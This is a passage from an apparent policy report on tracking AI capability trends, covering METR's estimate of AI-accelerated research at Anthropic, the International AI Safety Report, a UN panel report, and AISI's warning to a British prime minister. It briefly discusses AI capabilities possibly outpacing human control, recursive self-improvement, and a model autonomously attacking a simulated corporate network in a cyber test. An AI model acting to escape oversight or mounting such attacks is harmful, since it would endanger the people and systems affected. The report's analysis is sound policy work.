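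METR also notes that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check. Naam's estimates for real research at OpenAI showed short horizons and slow growth at 80% success, which suggests that progress on doing everyday work reliably may be slower. These estimates don't contradict METR's figure for Anthropic, since they concern a different company, but they are a good reason not to assume that a doubling on well-specified tasks makes AI twice as useful.

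OpenAI staff told the company that agents are still weak in the parts of research that are hardest to test, lacking judgement about which ideas to pursue and sometimes producing poor work that needs close review. According to Infobae, researchers who work on base training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and one credited it with key insights. These accounts are anecdotal, but if the change continued, it would weaken the argument that AI only speeds up routine work.

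Others think METR's estimate may be too low. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further, and thinks automating more research tasks could speed up progress again. It found no major bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, though its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. thezvi was not surprised by the result and criticised forecasters who had expected less, including one who predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

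The estimate of 1.9 is therefore best read as good evidence that Anthropic's measured progress has sped up, but weaker evidence of how much or why. Outsiders can look for effects beyond the benchmarks. METR lists an August 2026 note in which Cunningham and Rush examined public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had sped them up. Such records don't depend on a company's cooperation, but discoveries can come long after the research that led to them, and their number also depends on how many people are looking.

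### What a government could verify

METR's full report was about 100 pages long. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the key evidence. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the missing evidence. METR acknowledged that readers must therefore rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

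Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

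His argument against publishing the evidence is reasonable, but it is much weaker against showing it to a government body that can keep it confidential. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests unreleased models, and its officials could read an unredacted report without giving it to competitors. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence, and thezvi supports the idea.

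Independent access also matters because companies have mixed incentives, so even an honest company should not be the only judge of how much AI speeds up its research. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during METR's assessment. Evidence of rapid self-improvement might attract investors, while a figure below the company's own threshold might help it avoid new restrictions.

Some proposals would make reporting depend less on companies' goodwill. OpenAI has called for required public reporting of indicators of recursive self-improvement. It stressed that this call does not mean it aims to make AI development fully autonomous. In October, METR had already proposed questions about AI research acceleration that it thinks the public needs answered to judge the risk of losing control of AI.

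A reporting law would need common definitions, since nobody can compare Anthropic's figure for the share of work that Claude leads with OpenAI's success rates. It would also need a way to check the figures. The table lists some possible checks for the indicators the companies already use.

| Indicator | Possible check by officials | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research that AI leads | Have people rate a random sample of the work again | Depends on what counts as leading |
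| Agents' success on research tasks | Re-mark a sample and compare tasks of the same kind | Staff may change what they delegate |
| Time that agents spend working | Inspect usage records | More activity may not mean more progress |
| Internal capability index | Rerun some tests on the unreleased models | Favours tasks that are easy to mark |
| Base-model perplexity | Test the models on text kept secret from developers | Misses gains from later training |

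Of these indicators, the internal capability index comes closest to measuring progress, and it would be the most useful to require first. Officials would need each model's scores and the date staff began using it. The other indicators could help explain a change of pace, for example by showing whether agents had started doing more of the research before the index began rising faster.

To estimate how much AI speeds up AI research, officials would also need data on staff numbers and computing power, so they could account for other causes of faster progress. Even then, they could not observe how fast the company would have progressed without AI. A company could test part of this by giving some comparable research projects less AI help than others, but it would have to accept slower work on those projects, and its staff might object, as developers in METR's study did.

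## Combining the evidence for many governments: the International AI Safety Report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the United Nations set up in 2025, found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Few governments could therefore check a company's figures even if they were allowed to see them. Ministers in countries without this expertise rely on others to gather and interpret the evidence. The International AI Safety Report does this for about 30 countries. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026.

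### How the report is made

The countries at the Bletchley summit in 2023 asked for a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and what risks it brings. The British government commissioned the report, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), and AISI shares the secretariat with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, whose process Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe as follows:

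1. A team of more than 30 people drafts the text from existing research. The 2026 edition uses evidence published before December 2025.
2. Outside specialists review the early drafts.
3. An advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, companies and civil society organisations review a combined draft.
4. The writers consider the comments and adopt those they think appropriate.

Governments and international organisations nominate the members of the advisory panel, who give technical feedback only. The writers also take comments from government reviewers but have full discretion over the content, and Bengio, as chair, has ultimate responsibility for it. The report makes no specific policy recommendations.

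A government that "backs" the report has therefore nominated an expert but has not endorsed the findings, as a disclaimer in the report makes clear. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries nominated experts, including Britain, China, India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. So did the European Union, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies.

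The United States is not on the list, although American developers produced almost two thirds of the notable AI models of 2024. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) had listed 30 countries in November 2025, one more than in February. Many researchers at American universities still helped to write or review the 2026 edition, and so did Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies know their own models best, so they can correct mistakes, but they have an interest in how the report describes their products. The main protection against this is that the writers can reject comments.

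### From measurements to statements

The second edition opens with a list of developments since the first. One is that AI agents can now "reliably" complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. These figures are METR's 80% time horizons, so "reliably" means four times out of five. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge later in the report that this success rate is probably too low for many professional uses.

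The press release for the International AI Safety Report (2026) described the same progress differently, saying that AI systems could complete some software tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours". That fits the 50% horizon, which the report puts at just over two hours. Both statements are defensible, but a minister who read only the press release would think the systems were several times as capable as they would seem from the list alone.

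The report also gives METR's doubling time of seven months for the period since 2019. At that rate, a horizon of 30 minutes would have been nine minutes a year earlier, so the two statements agree. Bengio and colleagues extend the trend to predict that AI systems will complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030, at 80% success. In one place, however, they say that the "complexity" of the tasks is doubling. METR measures only how long tasks take people, and simple tasks can also take a long time.

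Other statements are harder to reconcile with the underlying figures:

- **Success on longer tasks.** A technical supplement puts the 50% horizon at 2.5 hours and the 80% horizon at 20 to 30 minutes, then adds that success falls below 25% on four-hour tasks. On METR's fitted curve, a model with those horizons would still succeed about 40% of the time at four hours. The lower figure may come from raw results on a few tasks.
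- **Computing power.** A summary gives possible growth of 125-fold by 2030 in the computing power used to train the largest models. The text below it gives roughly 3,000-fold if growth continues at five times a year. The gap is equal to two years of growth at that rate.
- **Efficiency.** Better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of two to six each year. Bengio and colleagues write that at the upper end of this range, models could need 10 to 100 times less by 2030. But a sixfold improvement each year would give a factor of about 1,300 in only four years, while a twofold improvement would give 16.

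The last two matter to a legislator because some laws impose duties for models trained with more than a stated amount of computing power. If developers need 1,300 times less computing power, a fixed threshold will miss a much larger number of dangerous models than if they need 16 times less. Anyone drafting such a law would do well to take the numbers from the original studies.

The report is more useful for its warnings about what the numbers don't measure. Bengio and colleagues give evidence of an "evaluation gap" between tests and real use. In one study, models trained to sound warm scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models, but their error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and their errors included unsafe medical advice. In another, AI slowed experienced programmers down by 19% on complex tasks, though they believed it was making them more productive.

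These studies show that the gap exists, but they don't give a figure for discounting test scores, and the gap varies by use. A legislator can conclude that a rising benchmark score doesn't guarantee an equal rise in usefulness, but can't conclude that real-world ability has stopped improving.

### Four scenarios for 2030

To show how much the future could vary, the second edition includes four scenarios that the OECD developed with advice from experts.

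| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Possible cause | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, but need a lot of help | Larger training runs stop paying off, or investment falls sharply | Aircraft speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can't readily learn new skills | Existing methods bring smaller gains | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
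| Progress continues | Do many professional tasks that take people a month | Computing power, data and methods keep improving | The steady doubling of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work, but mostly not at physical work | AI contributes more and more to its own development | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The OECD considered all four plausible, and Bengio and colleagues found little agreement among experts about which was most likely. They did not assign probabilities, which is honest but gives a finance ministry no way to decide how much to spend preparing for each.

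The International AI Safety Report cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years to 2024, which would mean tripling the pace. AI specialists gave a median of 20%, and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%. METR's November estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was a factor of 1.9, and the upper end of its interval was below three. But METR compared Anthropic's progress with a more recent period, so its estimate can't be used to settle the forecasters' question.

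Results from 2026 count against the first scenario, in which progress stops soon after 2025. The record score on Epoch's index rose by almost 20 points between December 2025 and November 2026, well above the recent average. Progress could still stall later in the decade.

The timing in the third scenario, "progress continues", depends heavily on which past doubling time holds. Going from half an hour to a working month of 167 hours takes 8.4 doublings. Starting in late 2025, that would take until autumn 2030 at seven months per doubling, which is close to what the OECD describes. At the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's 80% results since late 2024, it would take until autumn 2028, two years earlier.

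### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report calls the central difficulty for policymakers the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early, on weak evidence, may impose rules that are ineffective or harmful, but if it waits for strong evidence, people may already have suffered the harm it wanted to prevent.

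The thresholds based on computing power illustrate the first risk. They made sense when developers improved models mostly by training them with more computing power. Developers have since found large gains in letting a finished model use more computing power while it works, and a threshold that counts only training misses these gains. Open-weight models illustrate the second risk. Developers can't withdraw them after release, so evidence of a dangerous capability found after that point comes too late to keep the models from people who would misuse them.

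The biology trial by Hong and colleagues shows why waiting may not help. Developers had released newer models by the time the results came out, and if a government waited for a trial of those models, developers would again release newer ones before it finished.

Trend tracking eases the dilemma because capability usually comes before harm and is quicker to measure. It can't remove the dilemma, since the evaluation gap makes it uncertain how much harm a given capability will cause. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also describes the dilemma and considers it "serious but not insurmountable".

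One possible solution is a rule whose duties begin only when a test result passes a stated level. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw mentions such "if-then" commitments as a practical approach. A legislature could then pass the law early without burdening developers until the evidence arrives. However, an outdated or misleading test could trigger the duties at the wrong time.

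How easily a government can correct each mistake also matters. A legislature can repeal an unnecessary reporting requirement, at some cost to the companies that complied with it, but it can't undo the release of an open-weight model. Weak evidence can therefore justify a cheap, reversible measure sooner than an expensive or permanent one.

### How quickly the 2026 edition aged

The evidence in the second edition was at least two months old when the edition came out on 3 February, and a year old by the end of November. Time horizons would grow about 3.3-fold in that year if they doubled every seven months, and sixfold if they doubled every 4.6 months, the recent rate in the UN panel's report. The table compares some of the edition's statements with later measurements.

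| Subject | February 2026 edition | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks, 80% success | Half an hour now, several hours by 2027 | About four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, by Naam's estimate |
| Doubling time | Seven months since 2019 | 4.6 months since October 2024 (UN panel) |
| FrontierMath | Even chance of 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030 | 88% in 2026 (UN panel) |
| PhD-level science questions | Over 80% | About 95% (UN panel) |
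| Multi-day projects | AI cannot carry them out independently | 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, or two working days (METR) |

Models passed two of the forecasts within months. At the seven-month doubling rate, going from half an hour to four hours would have taken 21 months, but it took less than a year. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts for the mathematics forecast. Bengio and colleagues describe the forecast as covering undergraduate-level problems, while the panel's 88% also includes research-level ones, so the experts may have been even more cautious than the table suggests.

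The doubling times also differ because they cover different periods. Seven months was still a fair average for the whole period since 2019, and Bengio and colleagues based their projections on it, but the recent pace was faster. A newer edition would not necessarily fix this, because its writers would still have to choose a period.

The statement about multi-day projects has held up better. METR's result means that Mythos Preview would complete about half of METR's two-day software tasks, which are tidier than most real projects. Few employers would consider that success rate high enough for independent work. In October, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of the company's own four-to-eight-hour research tasks. The warning that testing was becoming harder has also proved right, since METR got three incompatible results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

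The edition's warnings about evidence therefore stayed accurate longer than its figures. A minister reading it in late 2026 could still rely on most of its account of the limits of testing, but should look for newer measurements of what the best models can do.

### Shorter updates between editions

Before the second edition, Bengio and his lead writers, Clare and Prunkl, argued in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that no single annual report could capture the pace of change. Their remedy was a series of shorter "Key Updates".

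The first update covered capabilities and their implications for risk. It came out on 15 October 2025, nine months after the first edition, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025). The department's *Second key update* (2025) dates the second, on technical safeguards and risk management, to 25 November. The department revised both pages on 1 June 2026 and still counted only two updates, which suggests that no further update had followed the February edition by then.

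Readers of the report got two updates and a full edition between October 2025 and February 2026, but apparently nothing in the next four months, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded earlier trends in cyber capabilities. Publishing an update whenever an important measurement leaves its expected range would help more than publishing on fixed dates, but it would require someone on the team to watch the measurements throughout the year.

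### The United Nations panel

The UN panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity. They come from all regions, with two each from the United States and China and one from Russia. The General Assembly gave the panel a scientific mandate, and the panel's work is meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, days before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. It covers much more than the International AI Safety Report, including human rights, education and unequal access to AI. On capability trends, the panel concluded that progress had not slowed and might be accelerating. It relied mainly on three kinds of evidence:

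- METR's time horizons, which had doubled every 4.6 months since October 2024, compared with 6.6 months before.
- Epoch's finding that the best score on its index had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before.
- Scores on individual tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

The panel states the pace more clearly than the February edition does because it gives the earlier and later rates side by side. But its chart, adapted from an Epoch AI analysis, only includes data up to December 2025. The highest mark on the chart's time-horizon scale is four hours, well below METR's estimate for Mythos Preview.

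The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report both say that AI progress is fast, but this should not count as two independent findings. Both use METR's and Epoch's data, and Bengio leads both groups. Two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. Both reports cite the same result on AI research tasks, in which agents beat people at two-hour tasks but did worse than people at eight-hour ones. The UN panel added that newer systems had probably improved on this, so the result is probably a minimum for what current agents can do.

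The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans to publish shorter briefs on fast-moving subjects as well as annual reports. According to its *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report is due in time for a meeting in New York in May 2027.

### What wide backing adds and what it costs

Wide backing gives governments a common starting point. A minister in Brazil or Indonesia may distrust figures from an American company or a British agency, but their own country's nominee has had a chance to challenge the International AI Safety Report. In negotiations, officials can then argue about what to do rather than about whose numbers to use. Fudan University wrote in a commentary that the UN report's true value was the high degree of scientific agreement that experts from different countries had reached in a very short time.

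The report also helps findings reach more countries. The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* covered the 2026 edition's release at a university in Kenya and reported its findings on cyber-attacks and deepfakes.

Bengio sees the report as a basis for international agreement. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the 2026 launch, he said AI was advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks, which left the next step "in the hands of the policymakers". He did not expect treaties from that month's summit in India, but thought such meetings helped countries to coordinate informally. As chair, he is bound to think the report worthwhile, but he is also one of the frankest critics of its speed. The 2026 edition describes reviews of this kind as "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field".

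Consensus explains only part of the delay. Governments don't have to approve the text, and only about two months passed between the cut-off for evidence and publication. By November the evidence was about a year old, and the other ten months came from waiting for the next edition. The Second Key Update listed the same kind of advisory panel as the full report, so shorter publications can keep their international backing. The writers could update a few important measurements every three months and leave the slower-moving chapters for the annual edition.

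The loss of clarity is harder to avoid. A text that needs the approval of a broad group of experts tends towards statements nearly all of them can accept, such as that progress could stall, slow, continue or accelerate. Members of the UN panel affirm broad agreement with its report without having to endorse every point. This lets the panel publish despite disagreements, but readers can't tell which findings some members doubted, or how strongly.

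Both groups could be clearer without forcing agreement by publishing the range of their experts' estimates, as the 2026 edition already does for outside forecasters. For example, if most writers thought a seven-month doubling time was too slow for planning and a few defended it, a minister would learn more from that split than from a single figure that nobody had objected to.

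## Choosing the figures and putting them before ministers and legislators

A minister may read only a few pages about AI trends before making a decision. The letter that AISI's directors sent to the British prime minister in November 2026 was four pages long. The writer of such a briefing must leave out most of the available figures, and which ones remain affects how fast the reader thinks AI is changing.

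### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Shows a rate? | Meaningful unit? | Survives saturation? | Can outsiders check it? | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Yes, a doubling time | Yes, hours of skilled work | Until the suite runs out of long tasks | Partly, since many tasks are secret | What a law should allow for when it takes effect |
| Expert-relative score | Only while models are far from full marks | Yes, the experts' average | No | Hardly, if questions and models are secret | Whether to review controls in one field, such as biology |
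| Capability index | Yes, points per year | No | Better than any single test | Yes, for Epoch's index | Whether the general pace has changed |
| Open-weight lag | Only if repeated | Yes, months | While the test still separates models | Yes, on public tests | How long a restriction would work |
| Dated threshold crossing | No | Depends on the threshold | Yes, the date remains valid | Only if the test is public | Whether to act on a capability now |
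| AI research speed-up | Yes, a ratio of two rates | Yes, "twice as fast" | Only if the underlying measure does | Hardly | Whether to trust an extrapolation |

None of the six measures does well in every column, so an official should choose one to suit the decision at hand. For a law that will take years to pass, the time horizon makes the best headline figure, because it gives both a rate of change and a unit that a non-specialist can picture. It should be reported with its success rate, since the same model's horizon can be hours at 50% and minutes at 80%.

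A capability index is a poor headline figure because few readers would know what a gain of 14 points a year means. It is more useful for checking whether progress has continued when the newest models are too capable for even the longest tasks in a test suite to measure, as happened in 2026.

Expert-relative scores are most informative when a model first matches the experts. A minister gains little from learning that a score later rose from 1.3 to 1.6, so an official could report only the date on which models overtook the experts.

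The reported date of a threshold crossing is the date of a test, which may be later than the date the capability first existed. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its hardest cyber test, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Zero Energy, as the test is called, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had spent five months building it, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-6 Astra had been out since September, so the capability was probably about three months old when AISI announced it. The result also doesn't show how fast capabilities are improving, because AISI has no earlier failures on this test to compare it with.

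The open-weight lag belongs in any briefing on restricting access to a model. The research speed-up works better as a warning attached to a forecast than as a headline, because outsiders can't check most of the evidence for it. A two-page briefing on cyber risk might therefore contain one time horizon with its doubling time, one lag measured on cyber tests, a few dated crossings, and a sentence on why the pace could change.

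### How people read fast growth

Readers can misunderstand even a well-chosen rate, because people tend to underestimate exponential growth. Two experiments from the Covid-19 pandemic tested ways of presenting such growth.

In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) described a country with 974 cases. If cases grew by 26% a day, there would be about a million after 30 days. If protective measures cut the growth to 9% a day, there would be about 13,000. Participants saw either these growth rates or the equivalent doubling times of three and eight days. They had to estimate either how many cases the measures would avoid or how much time the measures would gain.

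Most participants drastically underestimated the number of cases avoided. The error was smaller when growth was expressed as doubling times. When asked about time instead, the median participant correctly answered that the country would reach a million cases 50 days later.

AISI's two estimates of the doubling time for cyber tasks, 8 months and 4.7 months, are equivalent to growth of about 9% and 16% a month. The difference is clearer in terms of time than in percentages, which sound close. At the slower rate, models would take about three years and five months to get as far as they would in two years at the faster rate. A legislator can compare that 17-month difference with the time a bill takes to pass.

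In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 US residents the same data on Covid deaths, on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. A linear scale gives every extra death the same height, while a logarithmic one gives every doubling the same height. When asked which of two weeks had more deaths, 84% of people who saw the linear chart answered correctly, compared with 41% of those who saw the logarithmic one. The logarithmic group also made worse predictions and preferred different policies. Romano and colleagues recommended linear charts for the public.

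People had difficulty with the arithmetic of growth, so the same problem probably affects AI trends, and using doubling times and time gained should help there too. The advice on charts applies less well to AI trends. The newest point on an AI chart is usually the least certain, and a linear scale makes it dominate the chart. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. A linear chart also makes it hard to see whether the pace has changed, which a logarithmic chart shows as a bend. A briefing could use a linear chart to show the size of the change, state the doubling time in words and put the logarithmic chart in an annex for advisers.

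Neither experiment tested how worried people should be. Twice as many deaths is twice as bad, but a model that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. A minister who reads the curve correctly still has to ask what models could do with the extra capability.

### The same trend, presented badly and well

An official could summarise AISI's cyber results like this:

> AI's hacking ability is growing by 16% a month. The pace of progress has almost doubled in three months, and by the end of 2027 AI will do two days of a hacker's work on its own.

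The figures come from real estimates, but the summary is misleading. It gives a monthly percentage, which people read badly. It leaves out the success rate and presents an extrapolation as a fact. It also treats the change from 8 to 4.7 months as an acceleration over three months, when part of it may come from a change of method. A better version would be:

> Since late 2024, the length of cyber tasks that the best models complete four times out of five has doubled about every five months. Length means the time a human expert would need. If this continues, the tasks will be about six times as long in a year. An earlier estimate of the doubling time was eight months, but some of the difference may come from the method. Two models from April 2026 did better than the trend, but AISI can't tell by how much because the models solved nearly all of the longest tasks. The tests don't measure how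 models would do against a well-defended network.

This is almost three times as long. If a minister has time for only one figure, it should be the sixfold increase in a year, stated with the condition that the trend continues.

Figures also change as other people repeat them. AISI found that frontier models multiplied novices' odds of writing a feasible virus-recovery protocol by 4.7. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which confuses odds with likelihood. A rise from 20% to 54%, for example, multiplies the odds by 4.7 but the likelihood by only 2.7. AISI could have prevented the mistake by giving the two percentages. AISI also describes expert cyber tasks as usually needing at least ten years of experience, but Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* changed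 this to "up to 10 years".

Accurate figures can also leave opposite impressions. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), a TechRadar article on OpenAI's research agents, had different titles for social media and browsers. The social media title added that the agents "stumble on core software engineering". The browser title said that the agents finished 46% of multi-hour research tasks without human help, while top researchers ran up $23,000 a day in computing bills. A minister's view of the same data could depend on which title an adviser forwarded.

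### AISI's letter to the prime minister

British ministers were using AISI's results well before November. On 15 April 2026, the science secretary and the security minister told business leaders that AI models were becoming capable of work that once required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). According to the law firm Wiggin, they cited AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. The finding compared models without giving a rate of progress, but it was enough to support advice to improve security immediately.

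AISI's letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham covered a wider question. de Zoete and Burnikell dated it 29 November, and the Prime Minister's Office published it on GOV.UK the following afternoon. They drew on three years of AISI's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations, according to a detailed summary by the business site Inc. Russia. Their main warning was that companies' use of AI to build the next generation of AI could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027. The trends they cited included:

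- **Anthropic:** the share of research that Claude led had risen to 26% by August. AI played a substantial part in more than 90% of the research. The company had not recorded any fully autonomous development of new models.
- **OpenAI:** the average researcher directed almost six eight-hour days of agent work per day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. In September, the agents' work would have cost about twice as much at OpenAI's public prices as the researchers' pay, not counting shares.

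The starting date also matters for the OpenAI figure. OpenAI compared May with October and found an 11-fold rise. If usage was half a day in both January and May, nearly all the growth came in the five months after May, which implies doubling about every six weeks. The same growth spread over the nine months from January implies doubling about every 11 weeks.

De Zoete and Burnikell also explained why partial automation could be dangerous. If AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to do the checking, and mistakes those systems miss could affect later models. They added that companies use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some, so governments could learn of new capabilities late.

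According to Inc. Russia's summary, the directors acknowledged in the letter that they did not know when or by how much progress would speed up. Shortages of computing power or training data could slow it, as could AI's difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. Much of the data came from the developers' own assessments. The passage that Burnham later read out begins "we believe, though remain highly uncertain".

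### The hearing and the government's plans

On 30 November, Burnham gave evidence to the House of Commons Liaison Committee. The committee consists of the chairs of the select committees and usually questions the prime minister three times a year, according to Beyond the Vote's *Liaison Committee (Commons)*.

Burnham told the committee that AISI believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, and included the words about uncertainty. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that he also called the situation a dangerous tipping point but said it was not "all doom". ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* linked his remarks to AISI's research on cyber doubling times, including its finding that the strongest models since February had improved even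 faster.

The government announced several measures, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*:

- a Cabinet committee on AI, with Burnham as chair
- a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree during its presidency in 2027
- details of proposed international standards, which AISI will publish before the G20 meeting in Miami
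- access for other countries to AISI's expertise
- a National Cyber Action Plan, due on 9 December.

The Budget had already provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

Burnham wants the compact to rest on four principles he calls guardrails. People must be able to control AI systems and notice when something goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should benefit the public and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

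Burnham's G20 plan predates the letter, which gave him a stronger reason to hurry. On 22 September, he promised to make AI central to Britain's presidency, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). He modelled the plan on the small working groups that the G20 formed during the 2008 financial crisis.

A cyber-attack may have mattered as much as the trends. It had led the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people, to take services offline the week before the hearing. In The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, the journalist Tom Ough argued that it took the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. AISI had published its faster doubling time months earlier, before Burnham became prime minister.

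The timetable is slow compared with the trend. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates the Manchester summit to 27–28 November 2027, almost a year after the hearing. At AISI's February rate, the length of cyber tasks models can complete would grow almost sixfold in that time. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait until the summit to act.

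American support is also uncertain. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's position with that of President Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A compact without the United States would exclude the country where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

### What the trends support and what people inferred

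| Statement | Basis | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI | The companies' own figures | Well, though outsiders can't fully check the numbers |
| Cyber capability has grown faster than AISI estimated in 2025 | AISI's tests | Well, though the exact rate is uncertain |
| Self-improvement without people has come much closer | AI's growing share of research | Partly, because a rising share doesn't show when people will become unnecessary |
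| Capabilities could outpace control | Capability trends and the limits of current safety methods | As a possibility, because nobody has measured a comparable trend in control |
| The world is at a tipping point | Burnham's interpretation | Weakly, because no measure identifies such a point |

The statement about control compares two rates, and AISI has measured only one of them, the speed at which models improve at cyber tasks. There is no doubling time for people's ability to supervise AI. AISI did find that experts needed longer to get past one later model's safeguards, but that finding concerns misuse by people, not a model acting against its developer's wishes. According to The Straits Times, the directors wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. That is a good reason to develop and test better methods,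 but it isn't evidence that control will fail.

"Tipping point" suggests a date after which everything changes, but a steady exponential curve has no such date. A real tipping point could occur if AI began to speed up research more than each advance made further research harder, but the available data can't show whether this has happened or will happen soon.

Downing Street also described progress as "much faster than anyone expected", which is wrong because some forecasts from 2025, including the *AI 2027* scenario, were higher than what followed. Downing Street could accurately have written that progress had exceeded AISI's own trend.

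Burnham's figures on attacks are a separate kind of evidence. He told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. November's total was more than six times the monthly average for that period. At AISI's February rate, task lengths would have grown only about 1.7-fold between the middle of those six months and November, so capability alone probably doesn't explain the rise. Attackers may have adopted AI more widely, or organisations may have become better at recognising and reporting such attacks. IBTimes UK notes that Burnham gave no breakdown, and that he inferred the use of AI against the work and pensions department from the speed and nature of the attack while the investigation was still under way.

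AISI's announcement about Zero Energy the next day shows that a model can attack a complex simulated network without human help. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra needed 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of tokens. But the network had no human defenders, and AISI tested the models without the usual safeguards against cyber misuse. OpenAI said the public version had stricter safeguards.

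AISI added that there was "currently no evidence" that the acceleration in cyber capabilities would slow down, which a reader could take as a forecast that it will continue. The statement has to rest on AISI's other results, because a test that models solve at the first attempt can't show whether their progress is speeding up or slowing down.

Most of the measures Burnham announced do not depend on the less certain inferences. Better cyber defences make sense whether task lengths double every five months or every eight, and the government can dissolve a Cabinet committee that proves unnecessary. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published the day after the hearing, called for action from all organisations. TRT Haber reported that the NCSC considered risk analyses from 2025 or earlier probably out of date and advised disconnecting systems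 that don't need the internet. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said that none of this advice was new but that it had become more urgent.

### How Parliament and Congress learn of the trends

The British Parliament hears about capability trends mainly from ministers. In a 2025 letter about AISI, Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, cited the International AI Safety Report and promised to keep both Houses informed of the institute's work. On 8 July 2026, two Commons committees questioned the ministers responsible for AI. The Business and Trade Committee questioned the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), and the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Liz Kendall in *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026).

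AISI itself can be harder to reach. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to de Zoete on 7 September to ask that a meeting be arranged urgently. It had first asked almost two months earlier, in July, and had received no confirmation until that week. At the pace AISI measured in February, the length of cyber tasks models can complete grows by about a third in two months.

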